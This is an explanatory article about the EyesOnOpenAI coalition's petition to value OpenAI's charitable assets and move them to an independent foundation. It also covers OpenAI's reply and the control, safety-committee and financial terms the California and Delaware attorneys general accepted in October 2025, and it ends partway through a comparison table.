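# The EyesOnOpenAI coalition's demand for an independent foundation in OpenAI's restructuring

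## OpenAI's nonprofit and the plan to end its control, 2015 to December 2024

EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity. In 2025 it asked California's attorney general to value the charitable assets of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and move them to a nonprofit that OpenAI's leaders do not control. That October the attorneys general of California and Delaware instead allowed an arrangement in which OpenAI's existing nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

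Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the coalition's members wanted OpenAI's charitable assets "properly accounted for" and "an independent entity" to hold them. The coalition did not object to a for-profit OpenAI as such. OpenAI had charitable assets because it began as a nonprofit.

### The founding charter

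OpenAI's founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a nonprofit without shareholders. Two years later, they filed its certificate of incorporation in California with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the state's registry of charities. Under Article Third of the certificate, the nonprofit's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and the nonprofit would "seek to open source" it (publish it for anyone to use) "when applicable". The article also rules out private gain.

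Article Fifth declares the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. Its income and assets may never go to the benefit of a director, an officer or any other private person, a prohibited use that lawyers call private inurement. If the nonprofit dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public use.

At first, that property was mostly money. According to the coalition's account in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), initial pledges totaled $1 billion. But OpenAI (2024) reported receiving only $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, along with computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

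In 2020 the nonprofit changed its specific purpose to "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding AI research. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI means AI that can act largely on its own and do most work of economic value better than people can. The new clause is broader than the old one because it commits the nonprofit to an outcome for the whole world, not just to funding research. It is also looser in one respect, because it replaces the line about open source with a commitment to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable. A developer can distribute a system through a paid service and keep its workings secret, which is roughly what OpenAI later did. The coalition later called the change unlawful.

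### The capped-profit company of 2019

By the time of that amendment, the nonprofit no longer did most of the work itself. Its leaders had concluded that progress in AI depended on computing power that would cost far more than donors would give, and they guessed that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Investors would supply that much only for a return, which a charity cannot pay. In March 2019, OpenAI therefore announced a new entity, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019).

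The nonprofit set up the company as a limited partnership and made itself the general partner, the partner in charge. Most of the staff then moved to the company, which had around 100 employees and took over the research program. The coalition's petition lists staff, work product and computing resources among what left the nonprofit, while OpenAI's lawyers mention only "certain assets". Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* points out that the move also let OpenAI offer researchers equity, which a nonprofit cannot do.

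In return, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit received a capped equity stake, like an investor's, and the right to all profit left over once investors and employees had reached their caps. OpenAI says the stake equaled the fair market value of the transferred assets, based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had sought. From then on, the charity's main property was its financial interests in the company and the right to run it. The coalition and OpenAI later disagreed about whether the exchange was faithful to the charter.

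The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times the money they put in. Their round raised a little over $100 million, so they could in principle receive about $10 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. Microsoft, which invested about $13 billion over several years, reportedly agreed to a cap of $92 billion, or roughly seven times its money. The full terms are not public, but according to press accounts cited by the coalition, Microsoft would receive 75 percent of profits until it recovered its investment and 49 percent after that, with 2 percent going to the nonprofit until Microsoft reached its cap.

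The residual's value therefore depended almost entirely on how successful OpenAI was expected to be. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, in which case nearly everything would belong to the nonprofit. Under a more ordinary forecast, the nonprofit would receive very little, and only after a long time. In 2024 the company lost about $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion, and its internal projections showed no profit before 2029.

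On paper, the nonprofit gave up no control over the company. Its board governed the company, whose first legal duty was to the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, ahead of any duty to investors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Investors had to agree to these terms. The front page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an investor agreement, carries a warning that the mission takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" and that the company may never make one.

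On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because it had found him "not consistently candid" with it. It also removed him and Greg Brockman, another founder, as directors. Nearly all the employees sided with Altman, many of them threatening to leave, and Microsoft pressed for his return. By the end of the month Altman was chief executive again and the directors most critical of him had resigned. He rejoined the board in March 2024. The coalition says that people with money at stake overruled a charity's board. OpenAI says there is "zero support" for that reading. In its account, the employees were loyal to leaders they believed in, and the nonprofit came out stronger, with five new independent directors within months and a stricter policy on conflicts of interest. The employees' motives are hard to establish from outside, but on either account the board had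 full legal power to dismiss the chief executive and could not make the dismissal last. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit was acting under the control of its own subsidiary.

### The plan of December 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion, in a deal that valued it at $157 billion. The investors' money would reportedly turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. On 27 December OpenAI published a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interests in the old company for shares in the new one, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire its own leadership and staff for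 charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for the plan. It said investors at this scale wanted conventional equity, without caps and special clauses. It also argued that the existing structure served the nonprofit poorly by letting it do little besides control the company, and that the new structure would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced charities in history.

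The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* notes that OpenAI never wrote outright that the nonprofit would lose its vote over the company. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, complained in The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) that it had not explained who would hold the voting rights. The Delaware Department of Justice spent a year on the matter, and its *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is more definite. It describes the first proposal as one that would "remove the current nonprofit entity from overseeing the for-profit activities", which is also the natural reading of "run and control".

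On that reading, the nonprofit's board would first of all have lost control of the business. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's directors controlled the company, so they could replace the chief executive, block a payout or hold back a product. A PBC has its own board, elected by shareholders. *OpenAI struggles to price Microsoft stake in deal to become for-profit company* (The Irish Times, 2025) cited people close to the negotiations who said the charitable arm might be worth about $30 billion, most of it in PBC shares. That is less than a fifth of the $157 billion valuation. With one vote per share, the nonprofit could not have elected any director without the support of other investors.

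The plan would also have ended the rule that put the mission first. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, which here would have been OpenAI's mission. Directors may pursue public goals even at the expense of sales or profits, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explains. But they would not have been required to put the mission first, whereas OpenAI's investors had until then signed agreements under which the mission took priority in every conflict. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, later observed that a PBC can write a mission-first duty into its certificate of incorporation, but OpenAI's announcement contained no such term.

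The exchange is harder to judge financially. The nonprofit would have given up its claim to all profit above the caps in return for ordinary shares, which would rise in value with the company and could be sold to pay for grants. The shares might well be the better asset if OpenAI were merely very profitable, but the claim would have been worth far more if OpenAI built AGI and earned the enormous sums its founders had talked about, which was the outcome the 2019 structure had reserved it for. A fair price therefore had to compensate the nonprofit for giving up both an unlikely but huge payoff and its control.

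The nonprofit's work would have changed too. Its stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and controlling a leading AI developer was its main way of doing so. Charitable grants for health care and education give a foundation no say in how anyone builds or releases an AI system. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison of the plans, the nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety or security under the December 2024 plan.

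### Why two attorneys general had a say

Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no owners who can agree to reorganize it. Under the doctrine of charitable trust, its assets are permanently dedicated to its stated purpose. The people those assets are meant to serve are usually too many and too scattered to defend their interest in court, so the law gives that job to the state attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that in OpenAI's case, the beneficiaries whom the attorney general represents are "all of humanity".

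A charity may still sell or exchange its assets, but it must receive full value and use the proceeds for the same purpose. Control of a company has value because buyers ordinarily pay extra for it. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, put the premium for control of OpenAI at $30 billion or more and wanted it to go to a nonprofit entirely separate from OpenAI. How far the doctrine binds OpenAI's assets remains unsettled. Musk's lawsuit raised the question, but Fortune (2026) reported in May that the jury had found he filed his claims too late and that the judge had dismissed the charitable-trust claim without ruling on its merits.

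Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could review the planned restructuring because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. She opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze it, a level of involvement that is rare for a state.

California claims authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it operates in the state. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets and covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI has its headquarters in California and registered as a charity in 2017, giving an address in Mountain View. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, identifies the nonprofit as an organization covered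 in this way.

The two attorneys general could influence the company only because they supervised the charity that controlled it. Once the charity became a minority shareholder, they could still police its grants and finances, but the conduct of the AI business would be largely out of their reach. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* told them that under the plan they would lose their existing power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. They therefore had to impose any conditions on the company before the restructuring.

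On 6 December 2024, three weeks before OpenAI published the plan, Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, wrote to the company, citing the "irrevocably dedicated" clause and the office's duty to protect assets in charitable trust. Lamerdin asked what the restructuring would consist of, how OpenAI meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth, with answers due by 8 January. On 12 December Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, urged Bonta to stop the change, arguing that startups would otherwise learn to use a charity's tax status until they began to make money. When The Markup asked in January whether OpenAI had replied to Lamerdin, Bonta's office declined to comment on an ongoing investigation.

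## The coalition's petition and OpenAI's reply, January to May 2025

The coalition first wrote to Bonta on 29 January 2025, less than two months into his inquiry. The first page of its letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), is misdated 2024. Blackwell signed it with Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity, a national nonprofit that works to close the Latino wealth gap. Another 25 foundation and nonprofit leaders also signed, including those of The California Endowment, The James Irvine Foundation, the Asian Law Caucus and TechEquity. Labor groups joined in April, including the Teamsters' California lobbying arm and the United Domestic Workers. By then the coalition had about 60 members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

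Most of these groups work on issues like health, housing or wages, and their concern was charity law. Blackwell told KQED that they were not "wagging our fingers around the good or bad of AI". Like Meta, they feared that other startups would copy OpenAI and use charitable status only until they began to make money. Two members, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, were themselves set up with money from nonprofit health insurers that had become for-profit companies. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, Richard Tate, the head of the Wellness Foundation, said his foundation existed because attorneys general had made sure that Californians, not shareholders, benefited from such a change.

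In its January letter, the coalition asked Bonta to investigate both OpenAI's past conduct and its plan, and to go to court to stop the restructuring until an independent party had valued the charitable assets and a board with no profit motive could govern them. The coalition also promised a formal complaint, which followed on 9 April as a 29-page petition. By then the attorney general was the coalition's main hope within the state government, because AB 501, a bill that would have blocked the conversion, had been rewritten by its sponsor to deal with aircraft liens.

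### The argument of the petition

The coalition's case, as the San Francisco Foundation published it, has five steps:

1. The nonprofit held everything it owned in charitable trust. Its charter made that plain, and so did its conduct. By 2019 its assets included donations (almost $50 million in 2018 alone), a research staff, and technology such as GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT.
2. The transfer of most of this to the capped-profit company in 2019 was tolerable only because the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Here the coalition relied on federal tax cases about hospitals, in which the courts asked whether a charity in business with private investors had kept control.
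3. November 2023 showed that control had failed. According to press reports the coalition cited, the directors believed that Altman had misled them about safety procedures and had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments. They acted on those concerns and lost. (Altman gave up the fund in March 2024.)
4. The December 2024 plan would end even formal control. Under Delaware law the directors of a PBC owe no duty to the public, and only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue them for neglecting the public benefit. An attorney general cannot.
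5. The nonprofit's board had therefore shown that it could not protect the assets, and the attorney general should have them valued and moved to charities with independent boards.

The coalition also claimed private inurement, based on the reported terms of Microsoft's investment. Under those terms, the nonprofit would receive at most 2 percent of profits until Microsoft reached its $92 billion cap. OpenAI would have to earn between $180 billion and $205 billion for Microsoft to reach that cap, depending on whether the cap includes the return of the money Microsoft invested. The nonprofit's share would be less than $4 billion.

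Those lopsided figures do not prove inurement. Under one of the tax rulings the coalition quoted, a charity is in breach when private interests control its assets and use that control to obtain more than incidental benefits. Investors in a charity's subsidiary may earn a great deal if the charity struck a fair bargain and remained in charge. The inurement claim therefore depends heavily on the third step, and on whether the nonprofit negotiated with Microsoft at arm's length, which the coalition asked Bonta to find out.

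The petition ends by requesting a full investigation, with forensic accounting, and then a lawsuit. The coalition wanted a court to halt the restructuring and order an account of every asset the nonprofit had received, spent, invested or developed. It wanted the valuation to include the nonprofit's right to direct OpenAI and to total at least $97.4 billion. All the charitable assets would then go to "new or existing" charities that were fully independent of OpenAI and had the skills and track record to pursue its charitable purposes.

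That wording would have allowed the assets to go to members of the coalition, several of which are large grantmakers. OpenAI's lawyers quoted the phrase in their reply but did not raise this objection. However, the coalition's own legal argument would have limited who could receive the assets. To show that the nonprofit broke the law when it dropped its open-source clause in 2020, the coalition cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 case in which a California court ruled that a hospital charity could not use its assets to fund medical clinics. Under that rule, even a worthy new use is a breach if it departs from the charity's own purpose. The recipients of OpenAI's assets would therefore have had to work on safe and widely beneficial AI, which is very different from the usual work of a health funder or a community foundation.

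### The health-care precedents

The coalition's best evidence that a state could carry out such a transfer came from California's health insurers.

Health Net was a nonprofit health-maintenance organization whose managers wanted to convert it to a for-profit company and buy it. They would put in $1.5 million, and Health Net would pay the rest of the $108 million price over 15 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net* reported competing offers of $135 million and $200 million. By November 1991, Health Net valued itself at $127 million while outsiders bid as much as $300 million, and critics accused it of self-dealing because the buyout team dominated its board, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The California Wellness Foundation eventually received $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the new company's stock, according to the San Francisco Foundation's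 *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). Mergers later raised the transaction's value above $1 billion.

Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993, and regulators at first let it do so without paying anything to charity. Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013) says that in 1994 the state's Department of Corporations decided the deal had failed to protect charitable assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million, which the commissioner, Gary Mendoza, rejected. Consumers Union, an advocacy group, pressed for an independent foundation to receive the money, much as the coalition would in 2025. The department hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on how the new charities should be governed. Blue Cross eventually transferred more than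 $3.2 billion in cash and shares to The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

Both payments depended on a state law for health insurers. It required a nonprofit insurer that converted assets to for-profit use to give their value to charity, in return for its past tax breaks, as the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support* (1994) explained. The Department of Corporations had to approve any HMO's conversion, so it could withhold approval until the payment was large enough. The coalition gave the attorney general's office part of the credit for the Blue Cross settlement, but news reports from the time gave Mendoza's department the main role. Bonta had no comparable power over AI companies. He would have had to rely on charitable-trust law and, if OpenAI resisted, to persuade a judge.

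Attorneys general elsewhere had done that, although the coalition did not name their cases. Kentucky's attorney general sued Anthem, an insurer that had absorbed the state's Blue Cross plan, and defeated its bid to have the charitable-trust claims thrown out before trial. Anthem settled for $45 million. In Kansas, a court confirmed that the attorney general could enforce a Blue Cross plan's charitable obligations, and the plan settled for $75 million. These cases are closer legal precedents for OpenAI than the California ones, but they involved smaller insurers and produced much smaller sums.

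### What the nonprofit's interest was worth

In January the coalition spoke of charitable assets worth as much as $157 billion, and by April it was using a figure of $300 billion. Both numbers are valuations of the whole company, which investors agreed on when they put in new money in October 2024 and March 2025. They include the stakes of Microsoft, the employees and the other investors as well as the nonprofit's. When Blackwell spoke of "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets", he was attributing the value of the whole company to the nonprofit.

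The hardest part of the nonprofit's interest to price was its right to all profit above the caps, because the value of that right depends much more on the odds of a very large outcome than the company's value does. Suppose the caps total $300 billion, and the company has a 10 percent chance of being worth $3 trillion and will otherwise be worth $200 billion. The company's expected value is then $480 billion, and the right to the excess is worth $270 billion. If the chance of the larger outcome is only 1 percent, the company is still worth $228 billion, but the right to the excess falls to $27 billion. Two appraisers who disagreed only about the odds of building AGI could therefore differ tenfold on what the charity was owed.

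The petition's $97.4 billion figure was at least a price for the relevant assets, those of the nonprofit. A group of investors led by Musk had offered that sum for them in February 2025, and Altman had refused at once. The coalition treated the bid as the assets' minimum value. The bid was more than three times the $30 billion reported for the charitable arm under the December plan.

OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's bid a sham by a competitor who wanted to disrupt its fundraising. Caution was fair, since Musk owns a rival AI company and might pay more to eliminate OpenAI as a competitor than its assets would earn for anyone else. But Health Net's managers had also dismissed outside bids that proved a better guide to its value than their own figure. Musk's offer was probably most useful as a reason to commission a proper appraisal, which neither the petition nor OpenAI's reply contained.

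### The announcement of 5 May

OpenAI first responded by pointing to its charitable plans. In mid-April it named a commission to advise the nonprofit on philanthropy, whose members included the labor leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross (Fortune, 2025). Ross's successor as head of The California Endowment had signed the coalition's petition. The commission could advise on grants but had no say over who held the assets. OpenAI invited the petitioners to send it their ideas.

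On 5 May OpenAI changed the plan. The company would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would keep control of it and also become a large shareholder. OpenAI said its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. Jennings said she would review whether the nonprofit kept "appropriate control", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

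Former OpenAI employees had urged the attorneys general in April to preserve the nonprofit's control, so the announcement partly met their request, but the coalition had asked for something else. In a reply collected in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, Blackwell said that OpenAI had not dealt with "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit", and that it should transfer its charitable assets to a public trust with no ties to any for-profit business.

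### OpenAI's letter of 15 May

Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition in a 13-page letter to Bonta, which gave more detail about the new plan. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent before the PBC changed the mission or sold the business. The table compares the lawyers' main replies with the coalition's claims.

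| The coalition's claim | OpenAI's reply | Does the reply depend on the 5 May change? |
|---|---|---|
| The restructuring would end the nonprofit's control | The nonprofit keeps control, so there is no conversion | Yes |
| The 1990s health-care conversions show what to do | Those cases relied on a statute about health facilities | No |
| The 2019 transfer put charitable assets at risk | The nonprofit received fair value, set by an independent valuation | No |
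| Staff, research and technology are charitable assets | The charitable assets are mainly the nonprofit's equity | No |
| Investors' profits amount to private inurement | Charities may own businesses that work with for-profit partners, as Mozilla does | Partly |
| The assets should be valued and moved to independent charities | The claims fail, so the remedies do too | Partly |

OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. But the December plan could fairly be read that way when the coalition filed its petition, and according to the letter, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit's control in May.

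Blue Cross also complicates OpenAI's reply that there was no conversion. The department made its demand because Blue Cross had moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary, even though the nonprofit parent kept control and still owned 80 percent of the subsidiary in 1996. OpenAI therefore has to rely on the argument that Blue Cross was subject to a special law. It was right about that, but its lawyers seem to have cited the wrong law, section 5914 of the Corporations Code, which covers nonprofits that run health facilities. The coalition's January letter dates that group of provisions to 1996, four years after Health Net's conversion and two years after Mendoza rejected Blue Cross's offer.

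The strength of the lawyers' reply about 2019 did not depend on OpenAI's change of plan. If the nonprofit received full value for the staff and technology it handed over, it owned equity in their place, which would shrink the coalition's claim considerably. But the lawyers gave neither the valuation nor the appraiser's name, so only someone with access to OpenAI's records could check it. The coalition had also complained that OpenAI should have reported the transfer to the attorney general. The lawyers said OpenAI had done so, and cited a registration renewal from November 2020, some 20 months after OpenAI announced the new company.

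Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is a useful but limited example. A nonprofit foundation controls the Mozilla Corporation, which has earned money through deals with Google and Yahoo. A charity can therefore own a business if it stays in control, a condition the December plan would not have met. The example is of little use for judging OpenAI's terms with investors, because Google and Yahoo were commercial partners without a claim on most of Mozilla's profits. OpenAI had a stronger answer on tax-exempt status more generally, and it did not depend on the company's plans. Bonta's office had said in April, when it declined to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, that such questions were for the Internal Revenue Service.

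The new plan removed the case for an injunction against ending the nonprofit's control, and much of the case for making someone pay for that control. But a valuation was still needed, because the nonprofit would give up its right to all profit above the caps in exchange for PBC shares. By OpenAI's own account, that right was one of the nonprofit's principal charitable assets, so the charity needed a fair price for it no matter who ran the company afterwards.

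The coalition's demand for an independent board now rested mostly on the events of November 2023. OpenAI's lawyers answered that a majority of the nonprofit's directors were independent, and they listed the careers of eight of them. They did not say how many of the eight would also sit on the public benefit corporation's board.

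## What the attorneys general accepted in October 2025

Until May 2025, OpenAI's critics could all oppose the same plan. OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control divided them, because they had wanted different alternatives. The coalition wanted the charitable assets fairly priced and in independent hands, and did not mind if OpenAI became an ordinary business. When the San Francisco Foundation announced the petition, Blackwell said that operating as a nonprofit "may no longer suit OpenAI". The former employees, academics and advocates in Not For Private Gain questioned whether the nonprofit should sell at all. They wanted it to go on running the company because they thought the safety of AGI might depend on it. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) had drawn this contrast in April.

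### Three remedies

Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that no price was high enough for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, because no sum could buy as much influence over AGI as the nonprofit already had. The campaign asked the attorneys general to imagine a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig and the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart signed the letter.

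The coalition's best answer is that control is worth little if the people who hold it cannot use it. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he was back within the month. An independent foundation with tens of billions of dollars could pay for safety research or outside tests of AI models. Its directors would have no reason to protect OpenAI's revenue, but they could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

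In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent in September, Weissman asked the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its shares and its power over the company to new charities. Failing that, he asked them to at least send the payment for the profit caps to independent charities. He warned that the company would otherwise have a "double level of unaccountability", since it would answer to almost nobody except a nonprofit that it dominated.

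In principle, Public Citizen's remedy met both camps' objections because it would have put independent people in charge of OpenAI, but it was also the most drastic remedy. Weissman cited OpenAI's lobbying as part of his evidence that the company ran the nonprofit. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation of AI was essential, but by 2025 OpenAI wanted federal law to override the states' AI rules. That change fits Weissman's account, but a court would probably want stronger proof before it dissolved a charity.

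The May announcement weakened the case for any transfer because nobody was buying control any more. OpenAI told Bonta that the relief the coalition wanted was "not applicable". To move the assets anyway, Bonta would have had to prove in court that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their duties. OpenAI could also have cited Not For Private Gain's experts against him, because they had argued that leaving control with the nonprofit would best serve the mission.

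But those experts did not think the new plan was good enough. In a second letter that May, Not For Private Gain pointed out that a PBC's directors must balance profit against the mission, whoever elects them. If the nonprofit fired them for favoring profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might make the same choice. The campaign wanted the company's certificate of incorporation to put the mission first. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs, also signed this letter, which noted that in more than a decade no shareholder had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit in any reported case.

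Both camps still needed information from OpenAI. On 4 August the coalition, which had just taken the name EyesOnOpenAI, published an open letter to OpenAI with The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and the people who had led the writing of Not For Private Gain. According to Encode (2025), an advocacy group whose general counsel was one of those people, more than 100 people and organizations signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman. They asked OpenAI seven questions, about matters including its legal duty to the mission, its directors' financial conflicts, the profit caps and the commercial use of AGI. None of the seven in Encode's list concerns the coalition's main demand, moving the assets to another charity, although this was the best-known letter the coalition helped to organize.

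### The Foundation's stake

OpenAI gave a first figure on 11 September, when its chairman, Bret Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion. On 28 October OpenAI completed the recapitalization and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent was worth about $135 billion, as OpenAI and Microsoft announced together. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Either of the two large stakes gives the implied value of the whole company:

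- $130 billion ÷ 0.26 = $500 billion
- $135 billion ÷ 0.27 = $500 billion

The Foundation's stake was worth more than four times the $30 billion reported under the December 2024 plan, and a third more than Musk's bid. Most of the increase came from the company's growth. At the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, a 26 percent stake would have been worth $41 billion.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. The warrant pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI would have to be worth over $5 trillion by then. If it were worth $3 trillion, the warrant would pay nothing and the Foundation's 26 percent stake, if undiluted, would be worth $780 billion. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit would have owned all returns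 above the caps.

A rough calculation can help test whether $130 billion was a fair price for that right. The company's value was split between the capped claims of investors and employees and the nonprofit's own interests. If the whole company was worth $500 billion, the capped claims had to be worth at least $370 billion for the nonprofit's part to be worth no more than $130 billion. The reported caps for Microsoft ($92 billion) and the first investors (about $10 billion) total far less, but OpenAI has not published the caps on later investors and employees, which could be large.

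The check also relies on a $500 billion valuation that investors reached when they expected the caps to be removed. Weissman thought the company would be worth much less with the caps in place, and wanted OpenAI to pay the nonprofit at least the difference, but nobody can observe that lower value. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger cited in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Outsiders cannot confirm his estimate or OpenAI's without knowing the caps and the warrant's terms.

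OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and its earlier contract with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights. The nonprofit also gave up that exclusion, which has no obvious price. Transformer reports that the new contract gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including AGI if OpenAI builds it.

### Control and independence under the MOU

Bonta's conditions are in the MOU that the California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI signed on 27 October. Its central provision concerns the Class N shares, which give the Foundation the powers over the company's directors, its mission and any sale that OpenAI had promised in May. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue other shares that carry votes for directors. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares.

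The Foundation is not the only shareholder with power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points to a clause in the company's certificate that allows removal by a two-thirds shareholder vote, though the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. This seems a small threat to the Foundation's control for now. If the Foundation opposed a removal and every share voted, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, which they could not reach without Microsoft.

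The overlap between the boards matters more. At the closing, every director of the Foundation except one also became a director of the company, so the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors are mostly those directors themselves. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". That argument has some merit, since directors who know the business well can supervise it better, and the fight of November 2023 showed what happens when a board and its company are in conflict. But the overlap also removes most of the separation that the coalition thought necessary for supervision.

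The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The MOU keeps this committee within the Foundation and bars its chair from the company's board. The chair may still observe all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can order safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

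These are the strongest terms in the agreement and the closest to what Not For Private Gain had called for, but they have two weaknesses. The rule about serving on only one board applies to the committee's chair but not to its other members, all of whom were company directors at the closing. The committee's powers also depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

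The MOU requires a second nonprofit-only director within a year. It specifies a "current" director, so OpenAI could comply by having one leave the company's board, without bringing in anyone new. Not For Private Gain hoped for a new appointee with safety expertise.

A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but the MOU gives the word a narrower meaning than the petition does. It counts directors as independent if they are not employees or managers and the company's own board judges that they have no compromising interest. They may also sit on the Foundation's board. Bonta addressed the resulting divided loyalties by requiring annual training on what directors owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors when to put the Foundation's interests ahead of the company's.

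Bonta also secured 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but not the power to veto the change.

### The financial terms and the rights Bonta kept

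The MOU contains no valuation. Bonta agreed not to object "in reliance on" what OpenAI had told the office, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. OpenAI says the nonprofit's board had advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. That is better than a price set by management alone, but the same directors were about to join the company's board, and the coalition had asked for an appraisal independent of them.

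Delaware went further by naming fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of three aims, along with the nonprofit's control and the priority of safety. Jennings also had Moelis's analysis to draw on. The commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice published largely match California's, covering the Class N powers, the safety committee, the two nonprofit-only directors and advance notice of major changes. They also give the Foundation access to the company's research, models and staff, which it receives free of charge under the MOU. But Jennings's statement includes no figure for the stake or the warrant, nor any conclusion from Moelis about either.

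Bonta kept a good deal of freedom to act. The promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts and no later change makes its information out of date. The MOU does not settle either side's rights over any other transaction, and Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". An attorney general could still, for example, investigate the 2019 transfer or sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission. Either side can take a dispute about the MOU to the San Francisco Superior Court.

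| | What the petition asked for | What the attorneys general accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the plan | A court order to stop the restructuring | OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the revised deal went ahead |
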